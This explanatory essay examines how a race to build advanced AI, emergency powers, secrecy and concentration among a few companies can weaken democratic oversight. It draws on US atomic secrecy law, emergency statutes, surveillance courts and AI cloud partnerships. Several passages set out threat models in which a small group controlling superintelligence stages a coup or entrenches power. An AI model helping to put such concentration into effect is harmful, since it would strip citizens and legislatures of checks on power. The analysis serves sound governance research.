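# Emergency powers, secrecy and corporate monopoly as threats to democratic oversight of advanced AI

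## How a race to build advanced AI can weaken democratic oversight

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Democratic oversight is the ability of legislatures, courts, inspectors, the press and voters to learn what those in power do, judge it and stop it. Several scholars of law, politics and AI argue that a race to build advanced AI weakens this oversight through haste, emergency orders, secrecy and a shrinking number of developers.

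The race in question is mainly between the United States and China, and between the companies in each. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) defines a nearer milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. A race could weaken oversight even if neither milestone is reached, as long as ministers and executives act as though a lead of a few months could decide a great deal.

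### What oversight and liberal norms consist of

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences such as bad publicity, a fine, a resignation or a veto.

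Bovens insists that accountability requires at least the possibility of consequences, and that without that possibility the actor is only providing information. Transparency alone therefore doesn't make a company accountable. It could publish 200 pages about its newest model while no one had the right to question it or the power to act on its answers. The work of holding an actor to account is also usually split between bodies. An audit office can expose a failure but rarely has the power to correct it, so it relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. If the auditors lose access to the facts, parliament can still apply that pressure but doesn't know where it is needed.

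Bovens is mostly describing scrutiny after the event. Oversight of advanced AI has to start earlier, and the power to stop a decision matters most before officials carry it out, because nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it, and a government may find it hard to withdraw a system that its army already relies on.

"Liberal norms" are the wider rules that make such scrutiny possible. "Liberal" here means limiting power, not left of centre as in American usage. Bullock and colleagues list the institutions of a free society as the rule of law with independent judges, separated powers, individual rights, competitive markets and a free press. Applied to AI, these amount to four requirements: governments rule by published law, not private instruction; different bodies make the law, carry it out and judge disputes about it; people can criticise those in power without punishment; and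 both competitors and courts can challenge private power.

### From haste to lost oversight

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each team chooses a level of safety between 0, which guarantees a disaster, and 1, which rules one out. Less safety means a better chance of winning, so every team has a reason to cut it, and each cut encourages the others to do the same. The model doesn't cover legislative oversight, but a month spent answering a legislature's questions delays a developer much as a month of safety testing does, so the pressure to skip it should be similar. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that speed leaves society less time to adapt to what the developers build.

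*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in a decade, while human thought and institutions' schedules would speed up far less. In its example of a twentieth century that runs ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The law also requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, a rule that MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect held up a Covid vaccine. The forecast of tenfold acceleration is contested, but a much smaller speed-up would be enough to make a 30-day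 review seem too long.

In a race to build advanced AI, urgency becomes a reason to set democratic review aside. Political scientists explain this with the theory of securitisation, and *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies it to AI. A politician or official describes something as a threat to the nation's survival and claims that ordinary procedure is too slow to meet it. This works only if the audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim and tolerates the extraordinary measures that follow.

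A race to build advanced AI can weaken democratic oversight even if no one declares a formal emergency. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters warned was needed to avoid losing the AI race to China. The moratorium never became law, but it would have removed a whole layer of oversight through ordinary legislation.

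Fear of rivals is also a reason for secrecy. The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a spy who copies them gets the benefit of the whole project at very little cost. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that a superintelligence built in a race would be developed quickly, in secret and without public input. Secrecy removes the information that every later stage of oversight depends on. In her book *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes how officials hide the programme, while the AI inside it is itself hard to interpret. A review of the book, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), points out that, as a result, Congress may not know which incidents to investigate.

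In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, who studies AI and political power at the research group Forethought, tells Gultasli that companies can keep secrets without any help from a government. Nobody outside a company can see its algorithms improve, whereas people notice new data centres, and some American communities have fought them. A developer might also prefer to keep its best systems for its own research so that it can pull further ahead, in which case the public would not encounter them.

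Cost and secrecy limit how many organisations can compete. Few can pay for the data centres, and fewer still can also meet the security demands of classified work. Davidson imagines a very powerful technology in the hands of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people. A government can command three companies far more easily than three hundred, especially if all three depend on it for contracts and licences. The public also loses the rival firms and independent experts who could have checked a company's claims. Patel doubts that the companies would restrain the government themselves, given how hard they push AI as a national-security imperative. The most extreme risk is a coup, which Katzke and Futerman think is far more likely to succeed if a few people control a superintelligence.

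Suppose a country's law lets the defence ministry put a new AI model in charge of protecting military networks only after parliament has had 30 days to review the plan. In that time, a committee would normally read the test results, hear from outside engineers and vote, perhaps requiring human approval for any counter-attack. Then intelligence reports suggest that a rival will field a similar system within days. The minister invokes an emergency clause and approves the plan on day three, sending parliament only a one-page notice. The ministry classifies the test results because they would reveal the model's weaknesses to the rival, and only one company has staff cleared to read them. When the model needs replacing a year later, that company is the only realistic bidder, the committee has no results from the first round to judge it by, and the ministry can cite the three-day approval as a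 precedent for another short review.

The later steps also reinforce the earlier ones. An emergency order sets a precedent for the next one, and a small circle of developers is easier to keep quiet. Secrecy also encourages racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In their illustrative figures, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Advocates of racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, the confidence to hold back has to come from verification, which is harder the more each side hides.

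### The case for speed, secrecy and few developers

There are also serious arguments for each step. A legislature that debates a cyberattack for 30 days while the attack is under way fails to protect the country from it. Constitutions contain emergency powers because democracies sometimes need them to survive. A democracy that loses a war, or the race for the technology that decides wars, loses its oversight too. Davidson, despite his worries, told Gultasli that democratic countries should develop advanced AI before authoritarian ones do. He also asked whether European governments could respond in time if a crisis like Russia's invasion of Ukraine unfolded within weeks.

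The case for secrecy is that foreign intelligence services can read whatever the public can, and no court order will bring back a stolen model. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which having more teams makes it more likely that at least one ignores safety and so wins. With fewer developers, there might be less racing, which was part of the appeal of the proposals for a single central project that appeared in 2024 and 2025. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that keeping powerful AI in few hands might reduce the risk of terrorism, but warns that it could worsen inequalities of power. Another argument for central authority is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

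These points are strong, but they justify less secrecy than the people who make them often want. They are a good reason not to publish a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to keep a judge or a cleared committee from seeing the file. Patel notes that Congress required the executive to review important opinions of the secret US surveillance court for declassification. The public learned a good deal from the redacted versions about programmes that had been hidden for years. Secrecy also doesn't reliably work. Secrets from the atomic bomb project of the 1940s leaked to the Soviet Union, and Katzke and Futerman expect an AI project to leak as well.

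The harder disagreement is over how much a short lead is worth. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and asks why anyone would give up permanent safeguards for such a brief advantage. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself very quickly will answer that a few months' lead at the right moment could decide the race. But unchecked control is also most dangerous under that assumption because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a system strong enough to overpower rival states would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens.

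Davidson proposes speeding up the institutions. AI systems could advise legislators and work through thousands of possible compromises in a day, with humans still making the final decision. This would help with the shortage of time but do little about secrecy. Legislators would also need a reason to trust the advice, which would probably come from a model built by one of the companies they are supposed to oversee.

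### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues give a reason not to respond to these dangers simply by weakening the state. They borrow an idea from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where a strong state and a strong society keep each other in balance. Outside the corridor, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan", powerful enough to suppress society, or an "absent Leviathan", too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) The corridor is narrow because both state and society keep trying to expand their power, and because new technology and foreign rivalry can shift the balance between them.

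AI could make a state too powerful or too weak. It makes surveillance cheap and removes the leeway in enforcement that many laws depend on. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police mostly overlook this when people do it, but in 2022 the software's behavior led to a recall. A state that could enforce every rule on every citizen with the same strictness would be very different, even if it passed no new laws. But if powerful AI spreads to private groups faster than governments can adapt, the state may lose its authority to them.

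A few dominant developers in the race are therefore a threat in two ways. They add to the government's power over everyone else if it commands them, and they become a power of their own if it cannot check them. Taking away the state's emergency powers would do nothing about a company that inspectors cannot examine. The corridor is a metaphor, however, and nobody has measured its width, so a court cannot use it to decide whether a particular order goes too far.

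### What would count as evidence

The link from emergency rule to weaker democracy has the most evidence, though none of it is about AI. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* examines sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This does not prove that emergencies cause the erosion, since leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a motive to declare one. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* traces the process in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, where formal emergency powers, equivalent powers under other names and mere emergency rhetoric all played a part. The institute chose countries where democracy had already declined, so the study can show how the damage happens but not how often. It also describes how the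 public and parliamentary staff helped defeat South Korea's martial law in a single night in December 2024.

Governments usually declare states of emergency lawfully. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Declarations that needed the approval of a second chamber were more likely to be unconstitutional, perhaps because governments in a hurry skip the extra step. If so, requiring another vote does not guarantee that the vote will take place.

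For AI, the argument gains support if officials cite a foreign rival when they bypass a review, if their orders outlast the crisis that prompted them, if they claim secrecy when judges or committees ask for the facts, and if companies that resist the government lose business without a published reason. It loses support if emergency orders lapse on time, if courts see the evidence and sometimes rule against the executive, if secret briefings lead legislators to change a decision, or if new developers keep catching up with the leaders. Davidson observes that the US Congress is often gridlocked and has largely failed to pass meaningful AI regulation. If Congress was not overseeing AI before the race began, the race cannot have weakened its oversight.

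## Atomic secrecy and emergency law in the United States, 1942 to 2013

An American president who wants to keep an AI project secret, or to take charge of one by order, can use laws that Congress wrote for the atomic bomb, the Korean War and economic sanctions. Congress has also tried to limit those laws, most seriously in the 1970s. Where it failed, the cause was often the rules on who had to vote, what majority was needed, and what happened if nobody voted.

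### The bomb that Congress paid for

In October 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt approved research on uranium. According to the Department of Energy's official history (2010), he believed the United States could not risk letting Hitler be the only one with extremely powerful bombs. The army took over in 1942 and spent about two billion dollars on what became known as the Manhattan Project. One of its sites, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, housed about 75,000 workers.

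Because Congress has to approve federal spending, some of its members had to know about the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disclosed after the war that the leaders of the House and Senate knew. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, they had the money hidden in appropriations bills and told other members that it was for the war effort and was not to be questioned. Almost all the other members voted to fund the bomb without knowing about it.

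Harry Truman, then a senator, came close to discovering the atomic bomb project in 1943. As chairman of a committee investigating profiteering in war production, he asked the managers of a suspicious plant near Pasco, Washington, to testify. The army was building the plant to make plutonium. On 17 June Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned Truman and asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. An official recalled in a 1945 memorandum, published by the research institute IEER, that the War Department had also refused to let the committee visit the site. The official added that members of Congress were growing impatient with the project's size and cost, and with being unable to learn anything official about it.

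Truman's restraint was reasonable, because the country was at war and Germany might have learned from a public hearing what the plant was for. But only his trust in Stimson settled the matter. No rule allowed even one investigator to see the accounts in private, so if the project had been a two-billion-dollar mistake, most of Congress would have learned of it after the money was spent. Truman himself received a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president.

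### Information that is "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved atomic work from the army to a commission of five civilians. It also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material such as plutonium, and using that material for power. The historian of science Alex Wellerstein tells the category's history in his book *Restricted Data* (2021), and a review in Physics World quotes the act's definition.

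Government information normally becomes classified when an official decides to classify it. Wellerstein points out that the 1946 act could be read much more broadly, so that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", whoever thinks of it and wherever they are. On that reading, a physicist with no government job could break the law by publishing her own calculations. In an interview with Wellerstein, D'Agostino (2021) summarises the justification, which was that the bomb posed such a singular threat to humanity that it needed a special legal construction. People who expect superintelligence could make the same argument about AI.

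The doctrine's best-known test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* notes that Morland had no security clearance and no access to Restricted Data. A judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether a private person's idea can be born secret. The Federation of American Scientists, reviewing Wellerstein's book, calls the policy constitutionally questionable and says it was last applied to privately created information in 2001. A similar rule for AI would reach much further into the private sector, because companies do most frontier AI research, whereas the 1946 act gave the government a near monopoly on nuclear work.

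The act also dealt with the problem that Truman's committee had met. It set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members could hear secrets in closed session, then question the officials and write the laws. This legal right to the facts, with some power to act on them, is roughly what Bovens means by accountability.

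Access to atomic secrets didn't make legislators good judges of what they heard. *To the Grave*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the record of a top-secret meeting of congressmen in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test. They debated whether they could ever trust the country's leading physicists, who agreed that the test had taken place. Over time the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also became one of the nuclear programme's strongest promoters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A small committee with sole access to a secret technology may come to see itself as the technology's guardian, especially if its members owe their influence to the programme's growth.

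### Secrecy orders on private inventions

Congress gave the government a narrower power over private ideas in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If officials judge that publishing an invention described in a patent application would be "detrimental to national security", the patent office can issue a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the idea. According to the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, the office withdrew 6,575 wartime orders after 1945, but nearly 2,400 were in force again by 1951.

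The act requires officials to renew each order every year, except during a war or a declared national emergency. Truman had declared an emergency over Korea in December 1950, and it remained in force for more than a quarter of a century, so officials did not have to renew the orders annually until it ended.

At the end of September 2018, 5,792 secrecy orders were in force, the most in more than two decades, according to patent office data obtained by the Federation of American Scientists. In fiscal 2017 the office issued 132 new orders and withdrew 28. Of the new orders, 39 applied to private inventors in whose work the government had no property interest. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 orders for the 600,000 applications received each year. At 50 to 130 new orders and a few dozen withdrawals a year, the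 total in 2026 is probably between 6,000 and 6,600.

One application in 12,000 is a small share, and most of the orders seem to concern military technology. Nobody outside the government can check this properly, because the government has not released its criteria. The act also does little to hide AI research from the public, because a company can keep a training method as a trade secret and never apply for a patent.

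### The steel mills and Justice Jackson's test

In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against the president six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither provided it.

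Courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that the president's power depends on what Congress has decided and is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. In November 1979, for example, President Jimmy Carter acted under a statute when he froze Iranian government property after militants took American embassy staff hostage in Tehran.

If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president can rely only on his own constitutional authority, and the outcome is hard to predict. The settlement that freed the American hostages in Iran in 1981 included a promise to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran. No statute explicitly gave the president that power, but the Supreme Court allowed the suspension in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

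The president is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes when it rewrote labour law in 1947, and decided against it.

Jackson also rejected the idea that an emergency creates powers by itself. He suspected that the Constitution's drafters feared that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies". His test is still the main legal obstacle to a president who wants to commandeer an AI company on his own authority. It also gives presidents a strong reason to look for an old statute with broad wording. One candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes it as a wartime measure that has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. By the 1970s there were hundreds of other such statutes.

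### Four emergencies and 470 statutes

The Vietnam War and the American incursion into Cambodia led two senators, the Democrat Frank Church and the Republican Charles Mathias, to ask what emergency powers presidents still had. Their committee began work in January 1973 as the Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency, a name that still appears on the cover of its *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973). The name refers to a single emergency because the senators at first knew only of Truman's, from the Korean War. They soon found three more: Roosevelt's of 1933 over a banking crisis, and two of Richard Nixon's, over a postal strike in 1970 and foreign trade in 1971.

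Nobody had an up-to-date list of the powers that these declarations kept in force. The final report of the renamed Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) explains how the staff made one. The air force had put the US Code on computer tape at a base in Colorado, and the staff searched it for terms such as "national emergency" and "invasion". Two teams sorted the several thousand hits by hand and ended with 470 statutes. One let the president close any facility for wire communication. Another let him stop publishing his regulations if the country was "threatened by attack" and he found publication impracticable. The senators thought this could lead to secret laws.

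These statutes were dangerous in combination because a single declaration could activate many of them, including ones unrelated to the crisis. An emergency declared over a postal strike could therefore help keep unrelated powers available years after the strike ended. The committee observed that most Americans then alive had spent their whole lives under emergency rule.

The National Emergencies Act, which President Gerald Ford signed in September 1976, kept the existing emergency statutes but regulated their use. Repealing them all or leaving them dormant had also been considered. A file in the Ford Library shows that powers from the old emergencies were to end after two years, which gave Congress time to replace any that the government still needed. For new emergencies, the act (50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651) requires the president to publish a declaration and send it to Congress before using any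 emergency statute. The president must name the statutes he is using, and the emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. The act also requires each house to consider every six months whether to end the emergency sooner.

Congress did not define an emergency in the act or specify what a declaration allows. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that what a declaration allows still depends on a long list of other laws.

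A year later, in 1977, Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the emergency law that presidents use most. It replaced part of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, one of 22 statutes that let President Woodrow Wilson take control of private property during the First World War. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a history written for Congress, recount how Congress extended the 1917 law to peacetime in the 1930s and how later presidents used it to restrict exports and foreign investment. In 1977 Congress confined the old law to declared wars. In peacetime, IEEPA lets the president block property and regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but he must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad.

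### How the repair of 1976 failed

The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which requires a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president for signature or veto. If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators could end the president's emergency powers.

This check lasted until June 1983, when the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha was a student who had overstayed his visa. Immigration officials suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives overruled them under a law that let either house do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. The reasoning also covered concurrent resolutions, because they are not presented to the president.

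In 1985 Congress therefore rewrote the act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of only 34 senators, and his own party almost always has that many.

The new rule was tested in 2019, when President Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall after Congress had refused most of the money. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two thirds required. Under the 1976 rule, the first votes in both houses would have ended the emergency.

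The other safeguard was annual renewal, which depends on the president alone. On 3 November 2026 Trump renewed the oldest emergency still in force, which Carter declared over Iran on 14 November 1979. The White House gave its reason in *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), saying that relations have not yet normalised and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. In September 2026 Trump also extended the emergency declared after the attacks of 2001 (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

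The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, the fullest public list, records 91 declarations between 1979 and June 2026, of which about 50 were still in force. Trump declared another in August, over the security of the electricity grid. Congress ended only one of the listed emergencies by resolution, the Covid emergency, and President Joe Biden signed that resolution in April 2023. The record-keeping is also loose. A second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House sent its renewal late, and the president then renewed it as though it had not lapsed.

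The total overstates how pervasive emergency rule is. Most of the entries are sanctions programmes against a foreign government, a militia or a list of named people, and Casey and colleagues point out that Congress has often directed presidents to use IEEPA in this way. Some scholars see the law as a quick way to do what Congress wants anyway. But while an emergency is in force, a president can add new measures to it. In October 2023 Biden's executive order on AI amended an emergency that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. The hacking emergency remained in force after Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. Presidents also used emergency declarations to maintain export controls when the statute authorising them expired.

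Courts can still set limits where Congress cannot. In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs, after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. According to Lawfare, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such an extraordinary power needed clear authorisation from Congress. But the ruling came a year after the first tariff order and did not end the emergencies, and a month later the president renewed the one over the trade deficit.

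WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* counts 21 declarations by Trump (13 in his first term and eight in the early months of his second), compared with 12 in Obama's eight years and 11 in Biden's four. Several reform bills would reverse the default by ending an emergency within weeks unless Congress voted to keep it.

### Secret courts and committees

Frank Church also led a better-known inquiry, into the intelligence agencies. In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee revealed that the FBI had tried to disrupt civil rights and anti-war groups, that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of international telegrams from the telegraph companies for decades. Until then a few senior legislators had supervised the agencies informally, and some preferred not to know much about what the agencies did.

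Congress responded by creating permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1978 it passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires government lawyers to ask a special court for permission to wiretap suspected spies inside the country. The chief justice picks the court's members from serving federal judges. They usually hear only the government's side, because notifying suspects of the hearing would alert them to the wiretap.

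From 1979 to 2012, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,000 applications. Officials often rewrote or withdrew a request when a judge objected, and in one three-month period in 2013 the judges obtained substantive changes to about a quarter of the applications, so critics were a little unfair to call the court a rubber stamp. Still, the judges heard only the government's side. The system faced a much harder test when the government asked for the records of almost everyone.

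### The telephone records

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The surveillance court had issued it to make a Verizon company hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The records included the numbers, times and lengths of the calls but not their content. The legal basis was section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the FBI obtain business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the few calls that mattered. The court had accepted this argument in 2006 and renewed its permission about every 90 days since.

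The court did act on serious violations of its rules, but only because the government reported them, almost three years after they began. It had allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers that analysts had good reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that the agency had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton then made the agency seek permission for individual searches for several months.

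The court did much worse on whether the programme was legal at all. It approved the collection in 2006 without a written opinion explaining how the statute could authorise it, and published its first full explanation in the summer of 2013, after the leak. A federal appeals court in New York, which heard both sides, ruled in May 2015 that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency, had reported in January 2014 that it could not find a single case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

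The intelligence committees knew about the programme, and most of their members supported it. Defenders could fairly say that all three branches of government had approved it. But two members of the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, thought the government was misreading the law, and secrecy left them little they could do about it. In 2011 they warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how officials interpreted the Patriot Act, but they could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was false but could not lawfully explain why. Many members of the House had voted to extend section 215 in 2011 without seeing the classified description the administration had prepared for them.

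In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection of telephone records. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government had to request them using a specific search term. The act also let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and introduced the declassification reviews that Patel credits with informing the public.

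Section 215 also had a sunset clause, under which it would expire on 1 June 2015 unless Congress renewed it. The president could not extend it by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. Supporters of surveillance therefore had to accept a compromise to get the votes they needed. Congress had already extended the section in 2010 and 2011, when hardly any voters knew how the government was using it.

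## How AI capability gathered in a few companies, 2020 to 2026

If an American president applied Cold War-era laws to AI, they would affect very few companies. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were ahead of everyone else, and a few American and Chinese developers were some months behind.

### What a frontier model costs

Outsiders estimated that OpenAI spent a few million dollars training GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a cost of $5 million in 2020 would grow to nearly $1 billion in 2026.

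Besides the final training run, a developer pays for researchers, failed experiments and the computers that serve its customers. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed an S-1, the registration document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $141 billion that it had raised by then. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about twelve years of sales. A newcomer with a better idea but no such contracts would struggle to test it at full scale.

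Ordinary processors can't train models of this size, so engineers link large numbers of specialised chips, called accelerators, to share one calculation. In April 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) named Nvidia as the leading supplier. Many developers rent accelerators from cloud companies, which run data centres for other firms. The cloud business also has few large companies. In Britain, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services take as much as 70 percent of what customers spend on cloud services, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*.

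Data and talent are harder to measure. A company with a popular chatbot can learn from what its users ask and where its answers fail, an advantage newcomers lack. Large companies can also hire a rival's staff. In March 2024, Microsoft hired staff from Inflection AI, a start-up building its own models, and acquired some of its assets.

### The cloud partnerships

OpenAI and Anthropic got much of their early computing power by selling stakes to the companies that owned it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, demanded documents on three of these deals. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

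In return for their investments, the cloud companies received shares and, depending on the deal, part of the developer's revenue, exclusive rights, a say in some decisions, and access to technical and financial information that competitors could not see. All three also develop their own AI models, as the FTC pointed out, so they could use what they learned to compete with the developers they had funded.

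Much of the investment also flowed back to the investor. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer on condition that the developer spends $3 billion of it on the investor's machines. The investor keeps its shares, gains a large customer and risks less than $4 billion. The developer has $1 billion left to spend elsewhere, but it has built its software around the investor's systems, so moving to another cloud would be slow and expensive. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned in the agency's announcement that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need.

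Commissioner Ferguson voted to publish the facts, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he told readers to skip the chapter on possible effects. He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He had a point, since the staff wrote that they had not analysed the effect on competition or asked whether anyone had broken the law. The report therefore documents the contracts' terms in 2024 well but offers only weak evidence of how they affected the market.

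The CMA had similar concerns after looking at more of the industry, where it counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It feared that companies controlling chips, data or cloud capacity might withhold them from rivals, that companies controlling popular apps and platforms might steer customers to their own models, and that partnerships would strengthen both kinds of control. It also accepted that partnerships can increase competition. OpenAI, for example, might never have become a serious rival to Google without Microsoft's money.

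Some of the ties have loosened since. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on most new capacity instead. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft also waived some of its rights so that OpenAI could join Stargate, a data-centre venture that began with $100 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, as reported in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). These two newcomers became giants without being absorbed by the established technology companies, but they still depend on a few suppliers of chips and data centres.

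### Measuring concentration

Regulators usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of sales and add up the results, so one large company counts for much more than several small ones with the same total share. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100, or 3,000 points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 points is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to such a market. Merging the two smallest companies in the example would add 400 points.

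A market with five or fewer sellers always exceeds the American threshold, because its lowest possible score is 2,000 points, when five companies have equal shares. British cloud services exceed it too. If Microsoft and AWS do hold 70 percent of the market together, they alone contribute at least 2,450 points (35 squared, twice).

The index works reasonably well as a warning that sellers may be able to raise prices, but it is a poor guide to who has the most capable AI because it counts only sales. Suppose the company with 10 percent of the market builds a model far better than its rivals' models and uses it only for its own research. The index stays at 3,000. If the company then stops selling to save its chips for research, the other three divide the market and the index rises to about 3,580. A regulator relying on the index would see more concentration but would look for the power in the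 three companies with weaker models.

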